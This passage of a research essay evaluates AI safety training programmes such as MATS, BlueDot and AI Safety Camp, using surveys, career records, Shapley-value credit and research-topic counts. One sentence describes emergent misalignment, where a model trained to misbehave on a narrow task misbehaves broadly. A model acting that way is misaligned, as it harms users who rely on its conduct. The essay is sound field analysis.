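Wentworth thinks recruitment is much of the reason new researchers choose easier problems. He believes most people who entered alignment in recent years came through university effective altruism clubs, whose members he sees as typical science and engineering undergraduates from typical universities. He thinks they lack the technical knowledge to see how to approach the hardest problems, so they have little choice but to turn to easier ones or fail.

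He would look instead for people at about the level of a physics postdoc, a full-time researcher who has finished a doctorate. The qualification matters less to him than the ability and knowledge that usually go with it, and he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He has tried training less experienced people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. If half of such recruits could make progress on the hard problem, instead of the 10 per cent in the example, four of them would be worth 20 of the others, a difference that would not show up if a programme measured its success by the number of people it trained.

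He also wants these recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that their colleagues will reward progress on the hard problems. Separation would be a sensible precaution if the main danger is crowding out. It would help less if the field is only becoming diluted, and it would cut the newcomers off from people who know the experiments on current AI systems.

Wentworth bases his claim that physicists do better on his own experience, and he gives the people at ILIAD, an alignment conference, as an example. He says many of them saw ways to attack the core problems and were making progress. But people who find a problem hopeless rarely attend conferences about it, so ILIAD would have attracted those who saw a way forward even if most physicists do not. Seeing a way forward also doesn't guarantee progress, since Bob felt that he was making progress and Wentworth thinks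 he was wrong.

A physicist's training may also be poorly suited to the problem. One participant in the discussion of *What just happened* thought intelligence was probably too complicated for good theories like those of physics, so any such theory would need wildly unrealistic assumptions. Someone replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton and life before Darwin, though some fields have remained messy. An early contributor to agent foundations also wrote there that the field has little to do with aligning the AI now being developed, and called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy". Enjoyment can draw people to a hard problem just as quick results can draw them to an easy one, but neither shows that the problem matters.

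A reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* says Wentworth is wrong about the technical background of MATS trainees. If they are more experienced than he supposes, he may be blaming student groups for choices that better-qualified people also make. The argument about Alice and Bob would still hold, because a funder who rewards visible results will favour them however able they are. The case for physicists would be weaker, because more technical training apparently would not be enough to keep people on the hard problems.

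Several steps in Wentworth's argument could be tested. Career records could show whether people who start on hard problems leave or change topic sooner than others. Grant records could show whether funders drop people who have no visible results, and whether those already working on hard problems lost support as the field grew. A funder could also pay a group of physicists and a group of recent graduates to work on the same problem for two years and compare them. Someone would still have to judge each group's progress, and Wentworth and his critics would probably disagree about that too.

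### If most of the benefit comes from outside research

The dispute over hard and easy problems may matter less than it seems. In the 2026 discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one commenter claimed that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research. The commenter thought most of it comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI, how much is at stake and what might reduce the risk. They also considered tools that help countries, companies or politicians coordinate an important source of impact. The commenter said that one could accept this claim without thinking most current alignment work is useless.

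If that is right, Alice's move to technical governance may be the best outcome in Wentworth's story. Counting researchers on the hard problem would leave out most of what recruiting achieves, and so would the models built for the Center for AI Safety, which count only technical research. It would also be odd for so much of the field's training to prepare people for research. However, the commenter offered no measurements, and the value of public understanding is at least as hard to measure as the value of a research result.

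Another commenter replied that research ability still matters, because mentors and collaborators gain little from working with someone who cannot contribute, and that person gets fewer chances to advance. The commenter accepted that this applies much less to policy and communication.

People who leave research would still have an incentive to do work that is easy to see. A writer can count readers and a workshop organiser can count the officials who came, but neither can easily tell whether those people now understand AI better or will make better decisions about it. A funder who rewards large audiences could therefore select for popular work, much as one who rewards quick results could.

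## What participants say changed their careers

The obvious way to find out whether BlueDot's students would have entered AI safety anyway is to ask them. Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving asked similar questions in 2020 and 2023. It surveyed people who were further along than these students and who worked on global catastrophic risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics, or seemed likely to.

### Coefficient's surveys

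In 2023 Bergal's team heard from 329 people, including staff at AI companies and at research, policy or field-building organisations, as well as promising people at the start of their careers. The team asked each of them to name the four most important influences on their career path. There was no list to choose from, so they could name anything, including a partner or their own curiosity. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal reports that 60 per cent named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding.

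The table gives the four most common answers and some of the training programmes further down.

| Influence | People who named it | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research's bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
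| Atlas Fellowship | 6 | 2% |

MATS did no better than the Atlas Fellowship, which did worst in the Center for AI Safety's models, but six people are too few to rank either programme. MATS was also very new. Most of the effects people described date from 2020 to 2022, and Bergal warns against using the results to judge which programmes matter most now. She thinks more people now come straight to AI safety instead of through effective altruism.

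The 60 per cent figure is probably too high for the field as a whole. Coefficient found its respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organisations, and people who knew a funder was asking may have thought first of programmes it funds. Bergal says her team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data, but she published the uncorrected percentages.

A worse problem is that the team mostly surveyed people who had stayed. Rose wrote in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the 2020 survey was "primarily data about success stories" and captured very little about people who started towards this work and then left. The 2023 survey has the same limitation. Its table would show the same 82 people naming a university group whether the groups had 500 members or 50,000, and even if the groups had put off five able students for every one they recruited.

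### What the question asked

Bergal describes the two surveys as similar, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) published the wording it used in 2020. It asked people to list anything since their early teens that had raised the good they expected to do above what was normal for their peers, meaning people of similar ability and background, such as siblings or classmates. It told them not to worry yet about whether something else would have had the same effect. They then picked the four items that had helped most.

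Someone could therefore truthfully name a university group that they could easily have done without. They would be comparing themselves with classmates who never took an interest in AI, but estimating the multiplier requires comparing their life with what it would have been without the group. Open Philanthropy planned to ask about replaceability later in the survey, but none of its four main measures of impact uses those answers.

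The size of an influence also depends on how it is counted. A quarter of the 2023 respondents named a university group, but if each respondent gave four answers, university groups made up only about 6 per cent of all answers. Open Philanthropy published shares of answers for 2020, and judged that 45 to 50 per cent of the 867 answers had a clear connection to effective altruism or neighbouring communities. The rest included influences that funders cannot provide, such as a supportive family or an open-minded nature.

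Open Philanthropy also asked people to rate how much each of 34 named organisations, writings and meeting places had helped or hindered them. It gave more weight to the answers of people whose careers it expected to do more good. OpenAI did very well with this weighting because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. Open Philanthropy recommended mostly ignoring its own high ranking, partly because it could not tell whether people were crediting it for other organisations it funded.

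The 2020 survey had an unusually high response rate. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, offered each $200, and received 217 replies to a questionnaire that probably took about three hours. But Open Philanthropy chose whom to invite by asking advisers for people with promising careers, and some of those advisers worked at organisations in the survey. It could also see who wrote each reply, and many respondents worked in fields it funds, so they had some reason to be polite about its grantees.

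Despite these limits, the surveys are a fair guide to how people now in the field entered it. Rose had thought it plausible that a few efforts had over a hundred times as much impact as the rest, but found a much flatter distribution. The exception was university groups. Those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40 to 55 per cent of all the credit that respondents gave to groups of any kind, so the 25 per cent in the 2023 table may not represent a typical university. The advisers may simply have known more people from those four.

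### What the career stories add

Bergal could not publish the written answers from the surveys, so she asked some people whose work she thinks valuable to describe how they came to it. She published nine of these accounts and says she cherry-picked them to some extent. Two of the nine people work at Coefficient, and another directs MATS, which Coefficient funds. The accounts cannot be used to estimate how often programmes succeed, but readers can learn more from them about how a programme changes a career than from a list of four names.

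In most of these accounts, the important event was meeting someone. Neel Nanda, who now does safety research at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance. In his second year at university he had a call with 80,000 Hours, which told him he could explore AI safety without first being certain about it and put him in touch with people who worked on it. He already knew some of them but had lacked the initiative to write to them. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, credits students in Harvard's AI safety group who kept reminding him to apply for things. Aric Floyd, who presents videos about AI, says that personal approaches from well-known people made him think he had something to offer.

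Money sometimes had a similar effect. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded Apollo Research, says a personal grant removed his worries about whether the work was financially responsible, and encouraged him because someone had taken a chance on him.

Personal contact also ranks highly in other surveys. On one measure from 2020, respondents gave about 30 per cent of the credit to conversations and other direct contact with particular people, and 15 per cent to everything they had read or watched. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, a much larger survey of people in effective altruism, 38.7 per cent named personal contacts among the biggest influences on their ability to do good, more than named any other item. Respondents also named personal contacts more often than any other item as having harmed their involvement, at 13.2 per cent.

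Bergal concludes that programmes and events can change careers without being exceptionally good, because they bring newcomers together with people already in the field. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to start one. But the more programmes work this way, the harder it is to believe that any one of them was necessary, since somebody who missed one retreat might have met the same people at the next.

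Some accounts suggest acceleration instead. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient, guessed that being around people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety made her take it seriously about six months sooner. Julian Hazell, a colleague who commented on Bergal's post, said he would probably have reached AI governance eventually, but a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. Adam Kaufman of Redwood called Harvard's AI safety group "fairly counterfactual", but when asked to imagine life without it, he said he would have been more depressed and confused about what to do. That leaves open whether he would have ended up in another field.

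### What MATS alumni report

MATS asked its alumni more directly what it had changed, in a survey it published in 2024, and 46 per cent replied. Of the respondents with a publication, 78 per cent said it "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Ten per cent of all respondents said MATS had accelerated their work by more than six months, and another 14 per cent said by one to six months.

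Suppose that "possibly" means a 20 per cent chance and "probably" an 80 per cent chance. MATS would then be responsible for about 16 per cent of the publications if all of the 78 per cent had chosen "possibly", and about 62 per cent if all had chosen "probably". A paper that exists only because of MATS is also a smaller gain than a career that exists only because of MATS, since the paper's author might otherwise have written a different one elsewhere.

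The acceleration figures are easier to use. If the 10 per cent gained nine months each, the 14 per cent gained three months each and everyone else gained nothing, the average gain was about 1.3 months. In the invented fellowship used for the multiplier calculation, 18 of the 30 trainees gained half a year each, an average of 3.6 months across all trainees. Even if the 10 per cent gained two years each, the MATS average would be only about 2.8 months. But these averages leave out whatever MATS achieved by bringing in people who would otherwise never have entered the field.

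They also leave out the 54 per cent of alumni who did not reply. The 24 per cent of respondents who reported a gain of at least a month make up 11 per cent of all alumni. The true share could be anywhere from 11 per cent, if none of the non-respondents gained that much, to 65 per cent, if all of them did. Alumni who left the field probably had less reason to reply, so the true share is more likely to be below 24 per cent than above it.

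Thirty per cent said that they would have come without a stipend. That answer is probably more reliable, because it concerns one decision they made themselves. MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for its winter 2023–24 programme, based on alumni feedback. Even so, some of those who said they would have come without a stipend might not have done so.

Asking people to put a price on what they received is less reliable. After its summer 2023 programme, MATS asked trainees what the help from its Scholar Support staff had been worth to them. The average answer was $3,705 but the median was $750, so a few trainees gave very large figures. The help may have transformed their research, or they may have been more willing than others to name a high figure when they didn't have to pay it. We can't tell which from their answers alone, and the same problem arises when a few alumni credit a programme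 with their entire career.

### Four programmes, one career

Even if everyone judged each programme's effect on them perfectly, adding up their answers could give the wrong total. Adam Kaufman said that a conversation at a retreat was probably counterfactual for his current job, that an internship at Redwood was necessary for it, and that the Harvard group was probably necessary for him to consider such work seriously. All three statements can be true, but crediting each programme with one career change would count him three times.

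Suppose a student joins a university group, takes an online course, goes to a conference and completes a fellowship. If she had missed any one of the four, she would have become a banker. Each programme can correctly say that the field would have one person fewer without it, but adding up their claims would count her career four times.

In the 2022 user survey from 80,000 Hours, 59 per cent of respondents said the Centre for Effective Altruism had also influenced their career plans.

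Double counting also makes programmes look cheap. If each of the four spent $50,000 on the student, each could report a career for $50,000, although producing her career took $200,000. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, makes the same point about charities that are each necessary to save a life, and recommends dividing the credit with a method from game theory called the Shapley value:

credit for one programme = the value it adds when it arrives, averaged over every order in which the programmes could arrive

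Four programmes can arrive in 24 orders. In every order, the first three add nothing, because without the fourth the student still becomes a banker, and the last adds the whole career. Each programme comes last in six of the 24 orders, so each gets a quarter of the credit, and the four shares add up to one career.

The method also works when programmes can replace each other. Suppose the student needs the university group and either of two fellowships. Removing one fellowship changes nothing, so the ordinary counterfactual test gives neither fellowship any credit, although removing both would lose the career. The three programmes can be added in six orders. Adding the group makes the career possible in four of them, and adding each fellowship does so in one, so the group gets two thirds of the credit and each fellowship gets a sixth.

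Sempere thinks people should also use Shapley values to decide what to do. Suppose twenty people could each do a separate project worth 10, or all join one project worth 100 that fails if anyone is missing. Each person's counterfactual impact in the joint project is 100, so all twenty might choose it and produce 100 in total instead of 200. Each person's Shapley value in the joint project is only 5, so using Shapley values would lead them to choose the separate projects. This is good advice for twenty people planning together. But if nineteen have already committed to the joint project, the twentieth adds 100 by joining and only 10 by working alone.

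If a funder closes one of two interchangeable fellowships, the field loses nothing, because participants would have the same careers through the other. This holds whatever share of the credit the Shapley value gives each fellowship. Those shares are more useful for checking whether several programmes together claim credit for more people than the field has gained.

The shares of credit also depend on who counts as a contributor. If the fellowship's mentors and its funder were also necessary and are counted separately, there are six contributors with a sixth each. The fellowship, its mentors and its funder then have half the credit between them, where the fellowship alone had a quarter. The calculation also needs more information than a career survey collects. Someone has to say whether the student would still have entered the field under each of the 16 possible combinations of the four programmes,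 including none at all.

### Whether people can tell what helped them

Labour economists have tested whether participants know how much a programme helped them. *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2021) used randomised experiments on three American employment programmes to estimate how much each had helped different kinds of participant. It then checked whether the participants who were helped most also gave the programme the most credit.

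In two of the three programmes they found essentially no relationship. In the third, Connecticut's Jobs First, they found a modest one, mainly among older participants, and they suspect a better-worded question explains the difference. Participants seemed to judge by rough signs. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, by the same economists, reports that people in one of the programmes gave it more credit when it had provided more intensive services, when they were doing well afterwards, and when their situation had improved since they joined.

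A MATS alumnus who spent months in full-time research and now has a good job in AI safety would see all of those signs. He would be inclined to credit MATS even if he would have found a similar job without it. He may still be a better judge than the participants in those experiments. He probably knows what other offers he had and whether he had heard of AI safety before he applied, whereas few people can estimate how much training changed their wages. But nobody has checked the answers of people in AI safety against an experiment.

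More specific questions might help. McKenzie (2018), in *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, surveyed entrants to a business-plan competition whose winners received $50,000 on average. He asked winners and losers to imagine the opposite result and estimate the chance that they would now be running a firm, how many people they would employ and their monthly sales. The losers' estimates were reasonably accurate on at least some of these measures. Alumni have the opposite task of imagining that they had been turned away.

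A fellowship could ask every applicant, before announcing its decisions, how likely they are to be working in AI safety in two years if it rejects them. It could then check the rejected applicants' answers against what they did. If those answers were accurate, the fellowship would have some reason to trust the same forecasts from the people it accepted. Applicants would have to know that their answers could not affect their chances of admission, because someone who expects to work in AI safety anyway might otherwise hide that.

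## Where trainees go and what they work on

Career records show what people did after a programme without relying on their own views of its effect, but someone still has to decide which jobs count as AI safety. In a summer project, Christopher Clay did this for 647 people from nine fellowships: MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Tarbell, Apart, IAPS and PIBBSS. He picked programmes that he thought could lead straight to a job, and he included people who were still taking part. He judged that roughly 80 per cent were working in AI safety. About 30 people, or 4.5 per cent, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

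Clay used AI tools to extract the information, then decided by eye, without a formal definition, who was in AI safety. He worked quickly and asks readers to treat the results as directional. The 4.5 per cent excludes only people who were explicitly on a safety team, so the 30 could include lawyers, policy staff and safety researchers whose profiles name no team, not just people doing capabilities work. A commenter asked for a breakdown by company and role, which would separate these groups.

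The 80 per cent is more likely to be too high than too low. Someone halfway through a fellowship may count as working in AI safety. Clay's list also includes only 218 of the roughly 450 people MATS has trained, and people who left the field may be harder to find. If 80 per cent of those 218 were in AI safety but only 50 per cent of the rest, the true share for MATS would be about 65 per cent. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what is known about hiring in the field, also treats his figure with caution, suggesting that fewer people may stay after short or remote programmes, and after programmes that admit many people with little commitment to reducing AI risk. But it adds that programmes have more room to make a difference with these less committed people, if they do stay. A high retention rate can mean that a programme admitted people who would have stayed anyway.

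Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5 per cent) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 did one afterwards, so at least 13 did one both before and after. Clay was surprised that 11.1 per cent took another afterwards, because none of the nine fellowships is meant to be much more senior than the rest. One reader thought this reasonable, since some people may need six months to change career and others only three. The share taking another fellowship ranged from zero after Tarbell and IAPS, which had few alumni in the data, to 20.2 per cent after ERA, and was 6.9 per cent after MATS. Some of these people may have been waiting for a job, and the 80 per cent includes them if Clay counted them as working in AI safety.

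These figures also limit how much double counting there can be. If seven in eight fellows arrived without an earlier fellowship, most people in the dataset have not gone through a long series of such programmes. But Clay looked only at fellowships and similar training, and many of these people may have come through a university group or a conference first.

### What MATS reports about its alumni

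MATS gives the same 80 per cent for its own alumni, but it has measured their careers in several ways.

| Date | People covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, after the winter programme | Alumni who answered a survey | 3.7% working on capabilities |
| 2024, alumni survey | The 46% of alumni who replied | 49% working or interning on alignment or control, 29% doing independent alignment research, 1.4% on capabilities |
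| December 2024 | A group of 36 who had extended their fellowship, within five months of finishing | 61% full-time on AI safety, 22% doing some safety work, 17% without a job |
| 2025 | Alumni who finished before 2025 | 80% working on AI safety or security, 10% co-founders of start-ups in the field that were still active |
| Notice for summer 2026 applicants | Alumni, with no cut-off date | About 80% working directly in AI safety or security, around 10% co-founders |

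"Working on AI safety" covers very different positions. In the December 2024 group, MATS found that a third were independent researchers, 22 per cent were doing a PhD and only 6 per cent worked at technical safety organisations. Together, those doing safety work full time and those doing some made up 83 per cent, close to the later headline figure of 80 per cent. By 2025 MATS counted more than 200 alumni at employers such as Anthropic, RAND and METR, so many people evidently find a job after a period of independent work. The newer MATS notice drops the cut-off date, so its figure includes recent fellows, who have had less time to find work. That makes an unchanged 80 per cent slightly more impressive if MATS applied the same definition.

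MATS has also become more careful in interpreting its surveys. It surveyed alumni in late 2025 and received 123 replies. It treats the results as an upper bound on its impact because engaged and successful alumni are the most likely to answer (MATS, 2026).

Even a perfect count of who stayed in the field would not show how many people MATS brought into it. At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked its 63 participants what they would probably have done that winter without it. Twenty-four per cent would have done independent alignment research alone, and another 13 per cent with a mentor. Only 21 per cent expected to be at a technology company that did no alignment work. So up to 37 per cent would have done alignment research anyway, at least for those months, and most of those still in the field presumably count towards the 80 per cent.

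Someone at MATS later said in an online discussion that, according to data tracking alumni careers over time, alumni in safety roles outnumber those in capabilities roles by 8 to 1. The commenter didn't say how many people the ratio covers or how the two kinds of role were distinguished. Still, if 80 per cent of alumni are in safety, the ratio implies that about 10 per cent are in capabilities, roughly seven times the 1.4 per cent in the 2024 survey. Alumni may have changed roles since then, or MATS may have classified the roles differently. People who went into capabilities work may also have been less willing to answer a survey from a safety programme. If so, the surveys understate the share of alumni who end up in capabilities.

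### Whether sending people to both sides still helps

Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, accepted that training programmes might speed up AI by encouraging people who end up in capabilities work. A commenter who credits Kidd's post argued that a programme could lose many recruits to capabilities work and still do good, because the safety field is much smaller. In the commenter's example, there are 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, and MATS adds 500 people to each group. The number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher then falls from ten to seven. The commenter invented these numbers and thought an even split was very pessimistic, but a large gap between the fields is realistic. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that safety teams make up less than 5 per cent of the staff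 at each of five AI companies.

Whether going from ten to seven is an improvement depends on how the effect of research changes with the number of researchers. Suppose each doubling of a field has the same effect, so that effects are logarithmic. Then:

net effect = a × ln(1,500 / 1,000) − b × ln(10,500 / 10,000) = 0.405a − 0.049b

Here a is the good done by a given proportional increase in safety work, and b is the harm done by the same proportional increase in capabilities work. Safety has grown by 50 per cent and capabilities by 5 per cent, so the result is good unless b is more than about eight times a. The commenter looks only at the ratio, and so in effect assumes that a and b are equal.

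If effects are linear, so that each person adds the same amount however many colleagues they have, the sizes of the two fields don't matter. Sending 500 people to each side does good overall only if one safety researcher does more good than one capabilities researcher does harm. The ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers still improves from ten to seven, even if the world is worse off.

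There is little evidence for choosing between these assumptions, but the choice matters less for the split that MATS reports. If MATS adds 400 people to safety and 50 to capabilities, the result is good under logarithmic effects unless b is about 67 times a. Under linear effects, it is good unless each capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. The commenter who gave the 8 to 1 figure was more optimistic still, putting the break-even point near one new safety researcher for every hundred new capabilities researchers, but said that one to ten was not a crazy estimate. With fields of these sizes and logarithmic effects, one to ten is roughly the break-even ratio when a equals b. A ratio of one to a hundred requires a to be ten times b, an assumption the commenter did not defend.

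Both calculations need the number of people a programme added to each side, but career records show only where alumni ended up. If 300 of the 400 safety researchers would have entered the field anyway, and all 50 capabilities researchers would otherwise have worked outside AI, the programme added 100 safety researchers and 50 capabilities researchers. On the linear assumption, it then does net harm if a capabilities researcher does more than twice as much harm as a safety researcher does good. Career records could also understate a programme's benefit. One participant in the winter 2023–24 MATS programme would otherwise probably have sought a job as a research engineer at an AI lab. If MATS moved that person into safety, it added a researcher to safety and took one from capabilities.

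A different commenter objected to the labels, arguing that alignment methods that work only on present models may mainly help companies build stronger ones, so some of the people counted under safety belong on the other side. If that were true of half the 400, the split would be 200 to 250, and the linear test would fail even if good and harm per person were equal. The ratio argument therefore depends on what the safety researchers are working on.

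### What the field works on

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* also lists a founding year and research category for each technical organisation. The totals below add up his staff estimates for the organisations active in 2020 and in 2025 to show roughly how the mix of research has changed. They count Apart Research once, because it appears twice in his list.

| Category | People, 2020 | Share | People, 2025 | Share |
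|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed or miscellaneous | 80 | 52% | 200 | 33% |
| Interpretability | 0 | 0% | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 0 | 0% | 100 | 16% |
| Language-model safety | 33 | 21% | 82 | 13% |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | 29 | 19% | 29 | 5% |
| Agent foundations | 12 | 8% | 8 | 1% |
| Other | 0 | 0% | 73 | 12% |

Interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) and evaluations grew from nothing to more than a third of the total. Over the same period, agent foundations, the theoretical work that Wentworth tends to favour, fell from 8 per cent to 1 per cent. At first sight, this shift is consistent with recruits having gathered on problems with quick results.

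The figures are much cruder than they look. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* uses present staff numbers for past years and puts each organisation in a single category for its whole existence. OpenAI is therefore counted under language-model safety from 2016, two years before it released its first GPT model, and all 40 people at Anthropic are counted as interpretability researchers, although it has several other safety teams. A third of the 2025 total is in a miscellaneous category. The list can also miss independent researchers. It includes Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, each as an organisation of one, but not Wentworth. One academic commented that many people do safety research without belonging to a safety organisation.

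The table also shows why a falling share is weak evidence of drift. Reinforcement-learning safety, which concerns systems that learn from rewards, has 29 people in both years. Its share fell by three quarters because the rest of the field gained 460 people. Agent foundations did lose people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's ten researchers are missing from the technical list in 2024, when the institute appears in the non-technical list instead, as an advocacy organisation with a staff of five. Two new organisations added six people to agent foundations. The net loss of four was due to an established organisation's change of strategy, so it is little evidence of what newcomers choose.

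### How one programme's topics changed

MATS publishes figures on what its own participants work on, which are closer to a record of what recruits do. In winter 2023–24, 44 per cent worked on interpretability, 18 per cent on evaluations or demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, 17 per cent on oversight and control (supervising AI systems and limiting what untrusted ones can do), and 8 per cent on agent foundations. A year later MATS reported 23 per cent on interpretability, 22 per cent on evaluations, 31 per cent on oversight and control, 13 per cent on agency (a broader category that includes agent foundations), and 10 per cent on governance. The number of people working on interpretability fell from about 28 to 18, although the programme grew from 63 to 77 participants.

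MATS planned this change after deciding that its earlier programme had too much interpretability, and it announced that it would support more evaluations, oversight and control. It chooses mentors, who then choose participants. For winter 2024–25 it accepted 7 of 24 applicants to mentor in interpretability (29 per cent), compared with 11 of 18 in oversight and control (61 per cent). Its 12 advisers rated the applicants, and MATS accepted some with lower ratings to make the mix more varied. It accepted 6 of 15 applicants in agency (40 per cent), close to the overall rate of 44 per cent. There is no sign in these figures that MATS was turning theorists away, although someone who thinks evaluations and control are the easy problems could still complain that they took the places interpretability lost.

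The mix seems to depend more on the places on offer than on what applicants want. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026) covers most of the experimental research groups in the summer 2026 programme. It lists 13 groups on control and oversight, 11 on evaluations of dangerous capabilities and 8 on interpretability. Each area had between 600 and 700 applicants, but the interpretability mentors listed only 41 people as acceptable candidates, compared with about 60 in each of the other two areas. These figures leave out the theory and policy groups and Neel Nanda's interpretability group, which has its own selection process. The breakdown by area also counts research groups, so it cannot be used to extend the earlier percentages. MATS has since put most experimental research into a single track called Empirical, so building a longer series will require classifying the projects again.

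Organisers who control the mix can correct drift or cause it. When MATS selected mentors for winter 2023–24, it had about 60 participants in a field that it estimated at 500 technical researchers. It worried that too many mentors with one style of research might unintentionally steer the whole field.

Employers may have a similar influence. When MATS asked the same participants which organisations they wanted at a careers fair, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI came top. MATS attributed this to many participants working on topics for which these companies had leading teams. A commenter replied that the influence probably runs both ways, since people who want to work at such a company have a reason to choose the research it does. The commenter thought MATS could change this by selecting different mentors and participants, and would have liked far more governance. Kidd said that MATS had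 approached 25 governance researchers for the following programmes and that willing mentors were scarce.

### Counting papers

Another measure is the number of papers and posts on each research agenda, which *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists for the year up to November 2025. Its lists add up to about 770 outputs, excluding the separate lists for each company. Of these, 202 are on interpretability, 183 are on evaluations and attempts to make models misbehave, and 65, or 8 per cent, are on theory of every kind. Sparse coding, a way of breaking a model's internal activity into features that people can understand, has 44 outputs, and agent foundations has 10.

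A count like this favours problems that yield papers, and the reviewers say that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems". If a theorist produces a quarter as many outputs as other researchers, theory's 8 per cent of the outputs would come from 27 per cent of the researchers. The review is also a quick one, with about two hours for each entry, and a reader found that the titles listed for one research group did not match any real publications. This error hardly affects the totals, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences between agendas.

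Comparing editions would not solve the problem. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) is based on about one hour of work per entry, so a topic could gain papers in the next edition just because the reviewers searched more thoroughly.

The lists contain some signs of researchers changing topic. Emergent misalignment, the discovery that training a model to misbehave on one narrow task can make it misbehave much more widely, was a new agenda in the 2025 edition and already had 17 outputs. The people working on it were either new to the field or had recently been working on something else. Wentworth would expect rapid results when people flock to an easy problem, but one would also expect them after an important discovery.

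Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction in the same period. It reported that sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding, performed poorly on practical tasks, and it gave that research lower priority. The team later argued for a more pragmatic approach, which Arb Research describes as using simpler tools on concrete safety problems and giving up on a complete account of how a model works. Someone who thinks the complete account is the important problem could call this drift, but it could equally be good judgement, because the team had tried the more ambitious method and published evidence that it worked poorly.

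### The record that would show drift

None of these sources tracks individuals' topics over time, so growth in other topics can look the same as researchers switching topics. Suppose a field had 20 theorists among 100 researchers, and five years later has 20 among 600. The original theorists may have stayed while all 500 newcomers went straight to other topics. The original 20 may instead have left theory and been replaced by 20 newcomers. Or 100 newcomers may have started on theory and all switched within a year. The first case calls for recruiting different people, the second for finding out why experienced researchers left theory, and the third for longer support at the start of a career. The closest thing to direct evidence is Nanda's remark that MATS participants often, but not always, want to stay in the field they worked on there.

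A useful record would cover everyone who entered any of several programmes in the same year. It would note the topic each person preferred when they applied, the topic they were given, and what they were working on at six-month intervals for at least three years. It would have to keep people who left AI safety, because otherwise a topic that drives people out of the field would look like one that few people chose. For each change of topic, the record should include whether the person had results, whether their funding had ended and what reason they gave at the time. The topic categories would have to stay fixed, and whoever assigned them should not know which programme a person came from.

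The record would also have to include mentors and programme staff, because drift doesn't change the multiplier if they drift as far as the recruits. A finding that half of all recruits had left theory would mean little if half of their mentors had left too.

MATS already has much of the material. Its review of its selection process (MATS, 2026) used five cohorts of applications, mentors' evaluations, alumni publications and the alumni survey. Linking these by person and adding topics would give a first version for one programme, though it would probably be too small to settle much about theory. If 8 per cent of 450 alumni started on agent foundations, that is 36 people. Data on 36 people could show that most of them had switched, but could not reliably distinguish a departure rate of 30 per cent from one of 40 per cent. Several fellowships would have to pool their records to make that distinction.

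## Comparing accepted and rejected applicants

A programme's alumni record is much more informative when compared with how many of its rejected applicants ended up in the same kind of job. If 80 per cent of a fellowship's alumni work in AI safety, and so do 70 per cent of the applicants it narrowly rejected, the fellowship changed far fewer careers than the first figure suggests. In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, looked for such comparisons in what 17 training programmes and field-building organisations had published, including MATS, BlueDot, ARENA and Kairos, and found none.

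Only two of the 17 gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, only two published caveats with their headline figure, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. None had set its measures of success before a cohort began, so each could pick whichever measure looked best afterwards.

BlueDot claimed that 25 per cent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", without defining an impactful role or saying how many people the figure covered. The claim is hard to reconcile with the figures in the 80,000 Hours guide, where about 14 per cent of BlueDot's students had full-time jobs in AI safety. LASR Labs, a research programme, reported only in recruitment posts that 90 per cent of its alumni were in AI safety or security. Kairos raised $50 million with what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people.

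Thomas-Walters could audit only what programmes publish. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed internal investigations of MATS and never shared them. Those investigations may be good, but outsiders can't check them. Coefficient has also said that applicants for its careers grants varied widely in how they monitored their results, and that it was considering a project to set clearer standards. These grants go well beyond AI safety, and Coefficient expects most of them to create about $5,500 of social benefit per dollar. That forecast presumably depends on how many careers the grants will change, which a comparison group would help to measure.

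### AI Safety Camp and ML4Good

AI Safety Camp puts people new to the field into project teams under a research mentor for several weeks. It was the only programme in the audit that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd thinks that it did so because it had trouble raising money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to.

Holton and Yagudin's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* examines the publications of 101 people from three online camps. Twenty-one of them first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project. After excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, Holton judged that eight people (7.9 per cent) had plausibly turned towards AI safety after attending. In a survey, four of 24 respondents (17 per cent) called the camp pivotal. If it was pivotal for no one else,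 the share is only 1.6 per cent of all 249 people.

Holton settled on a range of 5 to 10 per cent and gave it a 70 per cent chance of being right. With 100 participants and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, that implies a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000. At 1.6 per cent, the range would be roughly $37,000 to $187,000. These figures exclude the participants' own time.

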